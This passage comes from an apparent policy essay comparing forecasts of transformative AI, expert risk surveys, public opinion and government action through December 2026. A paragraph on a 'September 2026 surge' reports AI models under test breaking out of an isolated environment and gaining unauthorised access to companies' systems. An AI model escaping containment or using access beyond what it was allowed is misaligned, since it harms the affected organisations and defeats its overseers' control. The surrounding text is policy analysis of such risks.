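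This review could not show how often warnings come true, even if it had no errors, because Hansen and Tickner excluded alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the suspected link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. That exclusion makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but anyone deciding how much to trust the next warning needs to count those cases too, because a society that ignored them was not being careless.

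Martin's evidence has a similar weakness, since he looked for forecasts that had been too pessimistic. In early 2020, many people also confidently predicted that the virus would amount to very little. A fair test would take every forecast that some group of experts made in a given year and compare the disasters they expected with the ones that followed. Even that test could not settle the matter for existential risks, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

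## Whether transformative AI is an agreed and distant risk

To count as an agreed but distant risk, like climate change and pension shortfalls, transformative AI must be far enough away to leave time for preparation, and most experts must accept that it is dangerous. This can be checked even though nobody can yet say whether the warnings about it are true. Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about how far away it is. They agree more about the danger than about the timing, but much less than climate scientists agree about warming.

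### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

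Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median date had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses AI to develop more AI.

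The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI. Since 80 per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The chance of this by November had been less than 4 per cent under even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's own model.

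Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends. If progress continues at its recent pace, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027. A trend in how productive people say AI makes them gives a date of mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. These results support one another less than they seem to, because most of them rely on evidence about a single company. Outsiders can't check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

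A much larger panel gave far later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Between 20 April and 11 May it asked them about AI that meets three conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
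- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates would be later without the assumption that such AI comes this century. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not, the experts' forecast is roughly 20 per cent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The forecast therefore passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

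None of these milestones is quite the same as transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. Another of the panel's questions comes closer, because it used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it will rank higher, with the rise of humans. Karnofsky used the agricultural revolution as a yardstick for transformative AI, so the panel in effect gave transformative AI about a one in three chance of arriving by 2040.

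| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it comes this century | April–May 2026 |
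| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes this century | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI with at least the impact of agriculture | 35% by 2040 | April–May 2026 |

The experts thought AI more likely to transform the world by 2040 than to outperform professionals in every office job by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 35 per cent is an average, which a few high answers can raise, while the 20 per cent comes from medians. But the two forecasts are consistent, because AI that was very good at science and poor at law could change the world without meeting the panel's definition.

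### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone requires more skill than the panel's, yet the group gives it roughly even odds of being reached before 2028. The panel's milestone does require the AI to be on sale and fairly cheap, and the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI exists. These extra conditions could add several years to the panel's forecast, but hardly twenty.

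However, the wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers were 69 years apart, so a date from a survey is a much rougher guide than it looks.

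The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates now. But most of the gap existed before the report. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland already expected AI to take over AI research around 2029 or 2030, about twenty years before the panel's median date for its own milestone.

Two results that came early suggest that the panel's forecasts have been too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In an earlier round, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous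 set of problems in mathematics. AI was used to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Neither result refutes a forecast about all office work.

Most of what remains is real disagreement, and much of it concerns what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such systems to build better ones, which build better ones in turn, so that AI can soon do the remaining kinds of work too. Someone who expects experiments, computing power or untidy real-world tasks to slow this process can accept every figure in METR's report and still expect transformative AI to take decades.

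Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best recent case for doubting the short forecasts. It compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR studied only Anthropic, so their findings may differ because they looked at different companies.

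Between these views, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems about as confident as the evidence allows. The best-known forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026, FutureSearch notes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

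Individual experts are also unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Transformative AI could therefore be a year or two away or several decades away, and nobody knows whether it is "distant". The most similar earlier case is Mosca's quantum computer, because experts expected it but could not say when it would arrive.

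### What experts agree is dangerous

The broadest recent evidence on the danger is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk might cause over the next five years.

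The experts estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest estimate, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. With practical and cost-effective precautions, it fell to 12 per cent. The estimate for AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend fell from about 17 to 9 per cent with precautions, and no risk fell below 5 per cent.

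These numbers are alarming, but the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. An event would count if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage, which is about what Hurricane Katrina cost. Shulman and Thornley reserved the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

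The figures are also averages, which can hide disagreement. If 80 experts give a risk 5 per cent and 20 give it 85 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, although no expert gave that figure and most gave one far lower. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as dangerous capabilities and unintended goals.

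Some of the experts volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field, so people worried about a risk were probably more likely to rate it. The experts disagreed about which danger mattered most. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 27 per cent included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed much more about responsibility, which for most risks they assigned mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments.

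Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who worked on AI in general and so had less reason to be worried beforehand, though only about 15 per cent of those invited replied. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds still thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

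*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a serious case that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to stay in control of AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Rapid recent progress in AI does not refute their argument, which is about how fast people put AI to use. But the argument would be much weaker if AI could speed up its own development before most organisations had adopted it.

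*Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. In the study, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. But for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent.

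Most experts accept that AI could do serious harm, so the risk is agreed in that broad sense, but they do not agree that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. No claim about losing control of AI has nearly as much scientific support as the claim that humans are causing climate change. Many experts also expect AI to do a great deal of good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5 per cent of experts thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

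### An experiment with three dates

If the date is so uncertain, it matters whether people respond differently to a near date. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace people in many kinds of job, such as nursing, teaching and software engineering. The forecast arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work and said which policies they supported.

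According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read none, but their views on policy were no different.

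UC Merced's article about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives conflicting accounts of how the individual forecast dates affected people. One passage reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. Another reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. The second account fits the study's abstract better. If it is right, warnings of imminent change may achieve less than warnings of distant change because they are less widely believed.

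The result agrees with the climate research on psychological distance, but if the groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points. The forecasts were also about jobs, and people might respond differently to a warning about human survival. The participants answered before attention to AI surged in 2026, and many of them had seen little of what it could do at the time. Some opinions have changed since then. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of American workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

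### Widespread worry, few votes

By the autumn of 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller partisan gap than on many other issues in the US.

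Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. More respondents worried most about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development.

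Such answers don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. People can also be concerned about AI but more concerned about something else. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but 73 per cent were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods and 74 per cent about the price of petrol and energy. Almost twice as many Americans were very concerned about energy prices in this poll as were very concerned about AI threatening human survival in the other, which took place within weeks of it.

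Voters in November's congressional elections ranked the issues in the same order. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI, so the share who named AI must have been small. Before the vote, AP-NORC had also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

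AI did influence votes through the issue of data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want one in their community. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres a central part of their winning campaigns. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, so the opposition is partly about AI itself. But earlier CBS polling traced much of it to concerns about the environment and local resources. A politician can win these votes by moving a data centre to another county, without making AI any safer.

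The public can worry about a risk for decades without making it a priority, as it has with climate change. Americans worry about climate change roughly as much as they did in 1989, yet it came last when Gallup asked registered voters in October 2026 how much each of 11 issues mattered to their vote. Twenty-nine per cent called it extremely important, compared with 50 per cent for the economy, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

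## What governments have done about warnings on advanced AI

Voters seldom rank AI as their top issue, but legislators have passed laws on it. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had adopted laws imposing duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. The US Congress and the British Parliament had not.

The record below starts from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others had given the warning earlier, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), but without the support of so many leading researchers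 and company heads.

| Date | Step | Level of response | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Binding rule | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Creates no duties |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Budget | Both operate under new names |
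| August 2024 | EU AI Act comes into force | Binding rule | Duties on advanced models apply; rules for "high-risk" uses postponed |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Binding rule | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Binding rule | Starts in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Trump invites developers to share models with the government before release | Procedure | Voluntary |
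| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Binding rule | Main duties start in January 2028 |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Procedure | A bill, not a law |
| September 2026 | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue | Procedure | No binding rule so far |
| November 2026 | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Statement | Leaders are to agree it in November 2027 |

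### Summits, institutes and a British promise

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Nine companies also voluntarily agreed to let governments test advanced models before release (Jackson, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, 2025).

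Later summits paid less attention to safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and the American and British governments declined to sign the closing pledge. India chose "Welfare for all, happiness for all" as the theme for the next summit, in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

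The safety institutes have probably been more useful than the declarations, because they employ people who can test advanced models. But the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). By comparison, Congress voted about $3.35 billion in 1998 for the year 2000 computer problem.

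British governments have been promising a law on advanced AI for three years. A week after the Bletchley summit, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament that a law would take about a year and "we don't have a year to wait", so the government had sought global agreement first (The Independent, *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*). Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models. By December 2025 it had not introduced a bill, as a contributor to LabourList complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration.

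On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also put global agreement first. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that international principles should precede a British AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for one. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four parts:

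- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still a proposal. Few people know what form it will take, and Britain may avoid any major move on it when it takes over the G20 presidency in Miami this month, according to Politico's reporting in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit. If Britain waits for the summit and Parliament then takes the year that Donelan expected, the law will come about five and a half years after the extinction statement.

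### Europe's rules for present harms and for advanced models

The European Commission proposed the *AI Act* in April 2021, two years before the statement. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and regulates "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. These rules address present harms and would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control.

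ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's AI Act was being negotiated, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Extra duties apply to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

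A voluntary code of practice details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code much stricter than what companies were doing when it appeared in July 2025. Each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but must do so in advance, which makes the limit harder to relax when a release is due. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but still has to comply with the Act.

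In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 to postpone part of the EU's AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will follow in August 2028. The postponement took effect six days before the original deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only gained time.

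Europe postponed rules on present harms, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties on the most advanced models stayed on schedule. Those duties are the most relevant to transformative AI.

### American states act before Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Legislators had already weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York's governor and legislature also weakened the state's RAISE Act. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

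The next table counts from the extinction statement to the day each duty applies.

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | Duty applies | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure models | August 2025 | 2.2 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | 2.6 |
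| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | 3.6 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Pay for an independent safety audit every year | January 2028 | 4.6 |

The European lag would be 1.2 years if it ended when the Act came into force, or 3.2 years if it ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. Counting from Bostrom's book would add about nine years to the lag in each row. Biden's order took five months, less than any of these laws, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

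The American fines are small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even for the smallest of them, a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Under the EU Act, the same company could pay €15 million. The Illinois audits may do more than fines, because an outsider will check whether a company follows its own framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that both parties, AI safety advocates and parts of the industry support the Illinois law.

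Counting state AI laws would greatly overstate how much states have prepared for transformative AI. Most of these laws concern discrimination or consumer deception, and the RAISE Act is unusual in addressing catastrophic harm, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In October 2026 New York also restricted emotionally manipulative chatbots for children, which may be good policy but does not prepare anyone for transformative AI.

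The federal government has twice tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the governor of New York signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

The federal government has put little in place of the state laws. Trump's order of June 2026 lets companies share models with the government before release but does not require it. Trump has also announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reported that the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in late September and endorsed self-regulation.

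The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than any existing law. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. One definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale might meet it. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it does not pass by the end of the session on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

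### China, and talks between rivals

China's binding rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement. The timing was a coincidence, since regulators had published a draft in April, before the statement, and the rules mostly control what chatbots tell the public.

The Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but has not yet passed one. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency announced plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The legal duties will depend on the text that legislators adopt.

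The United States and China have also started talking about AI again. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

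American and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The incident channel could still be valuable in an emergency if both governments use it.

### The surge of September 2026

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then resigned from Anthropic and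 warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes the surge of attention that followed.

Politicians reacted within weeks. Ten House members from both parties cited the escapes in asking their leaders to speed up pending bills. Possible presidential candidates quickly released plans. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had backed a Finnish-led call for compulsory tests of advanced models before release, but that the United States, China and Britain had not.

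Very little binding action has followed so far. By early December, the United States, Britain, China and the European Union had not passed any new law on advanced AI. California came closest when Newsom signed two laws in September that set standards for independent AI audits and create a register of auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But the legislature had ended its session on 31 August, before the surge, so the surge could only have influenced Newsom's decision to sign them.

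Asked about superintelligence on 28 September, a British minister pointed to existing regulators and international cooperation (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government has since taken the procedural step of creating a Cabinet committee on AI and announced another £500 million, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. That money has to cover the cyber defences of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of advanced AI.

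Three months is too short to conclude that the surge has failed. California's voters approved money for levees 15 months after Hurricane Katrina, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. On those timetables, a law prompted by the events of September 2026 would pass between December 2027 and January 2029. Attention may not last that long. In New Orleans, concern about flood protection had largely faded within three years of the hurricane.

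### What moved governments

Burnham's change of mind is the best-documented case. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team in the summer of 2026. When Burnham set up an AI taskforce in July, the UK government said it was meant to improve public services and promote growth. By the end of November he was promising to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda, and said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown.

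In those four months Burnham had seen the American incidents and the warnings from inside the industry. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute also wrote to him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". These influences are impossible to separate, but the letter probably mattered, because a prime minister can dismiss campaigners more easily than his own officials. Britain had that advice because it had founded the institute three years earlier, before anything had gone badly wrong.

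Expert warnings were enough to produce summits, institutes and some reporting duties, but calls for stronger measures grew only after incidents. Resignations also seem to prompt such calls only when they follow incidents. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, some with public criticism, but calls did not surge as they did after Coxon's resignation, which came weeks after AI models had broken into real companies' systems. Public opinion has had a weaker effect, though presidential candidates evidently expect it to matter by 2028.

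Rivalry between states has mostly held governments back from acting on warnings about advanced AI. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage super intelligence" and rejected any global scheme to control it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Europe defended its postponement partly as a way to stay competitive. But rivalry also gives Trump and Xi something to negotiate, since neither wants to slow down alone.

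Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that serious policy on superintelligence will become politically possible only once human-level AI is widely used and disrupting people's lives. The state laws suggest that modest measures can come sooner, but stronger ones, such as the bill to ban superintelligence, have fared as Leicht's argument would predict. Leicht also warns that a shock may come too late for governments to build the capacity to act on it.

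### Faster than on climate, or mostly words

Countries took 26 years from the Charney report to bring binding international limits on greenhouse gases into force. European duties on advanced AI began to apply 2.2 years after the extinction statement, and legislators wrote them before any AI catastrophe. The lag is still only 11 years if counted from Bostrom's book. On these figures, governments have responded to AI much faster than they did to climate change.

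However, this comparison makes AI policy look better than it should. Kyoto limited what countries could emit, while most of the AI duties require companies to describe, assess and report what they are doing. Finland also took 11 years after the Charney report to introduce a carbon tax, which made pollution cost more from the first day. If Bostrom's book was the first credible warning about AI, the fastest governments have taken about as long to act on AI as they did on climate change.

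Much evidence also supports the view that governments have responded mostly with words. Of the five binding rules in the first table, Trump revoked one and two have yet to take effect, so only the European Union's and California's are in force. No federal law requires American companies, which build most of the leading models, to take precautions against catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) found that American efforts were aimed largely at today's systems, with no robust plans for what more capable ones might do.

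Some of the steps governments have taken impose real obligations. A company that hides a serious incident in California now breaks the law, and the European Commission can fine one that ignores its duties. The resulting reports may help governments act sooner next time. But none of the steps has reached the highest level of response, which is protection that works. Britain's institute told Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, so a government that required every company to use these techniques could still be unprotected.

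## How much preparation time transformative AI leaves

If current safety techniques may not work on much more capable AI, researchers have to find better ones and governments have to learn how to check them. Both jobs take years, and nobody knows how many years are left. The main argument for starting now has four premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. The institutions and safeguards for managing it take years to build.
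3. Governments usually start late.
4. A strong reaction at the last moment may not be enough.

The conclusion is that governments should start preparing before experts agree on the date or the size of the danger.

Winter and Bullock argue for much the same conclusion in their essay on "radical optionality". They add that governments will end up overseeing any technology with such military uses, whether or not they have prepared for it. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend freely on the staff, information and flexible legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

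### Testing the premises

The argument requires only a real chance that transformative AI will arrive soon, which is easy to accept. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which expects it fairly late, in effect gave it a one in three chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who puts the chance over the next ten years far below 1 per cent can reject the argument on this point.

A motivated government can build an AI testing team quickly, but it can't count on getting an international inspection system in the same time. Britain announced its AI safety institute in November 2023, and within about a year the institute was testing models before their release. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953. It opened in 1957, but the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force only in 1970.

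Governments tend to start late on costly measures, though less so on modest ones such as Europe's duties on advanced AI. If safeguards take years to build and the danger may be near, governments should start early regardless of this tendency, which only affects how much persuading they will need.

The claim about late reactions is less certain for AI than for floods. A company can switch off a model within minutes, and the largest models run in a fairly small number of data centres, so an emergency shutdown is more like staying at home in a pandemic than like building a flood barrier. But a late reaction can only use what is already in place. A government that orders a shutdown has to know which systems to stop, have the legal power to stop them and believe that its rivals will do the same. It also can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has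 learned.

### Three arrival dates and three starting dates

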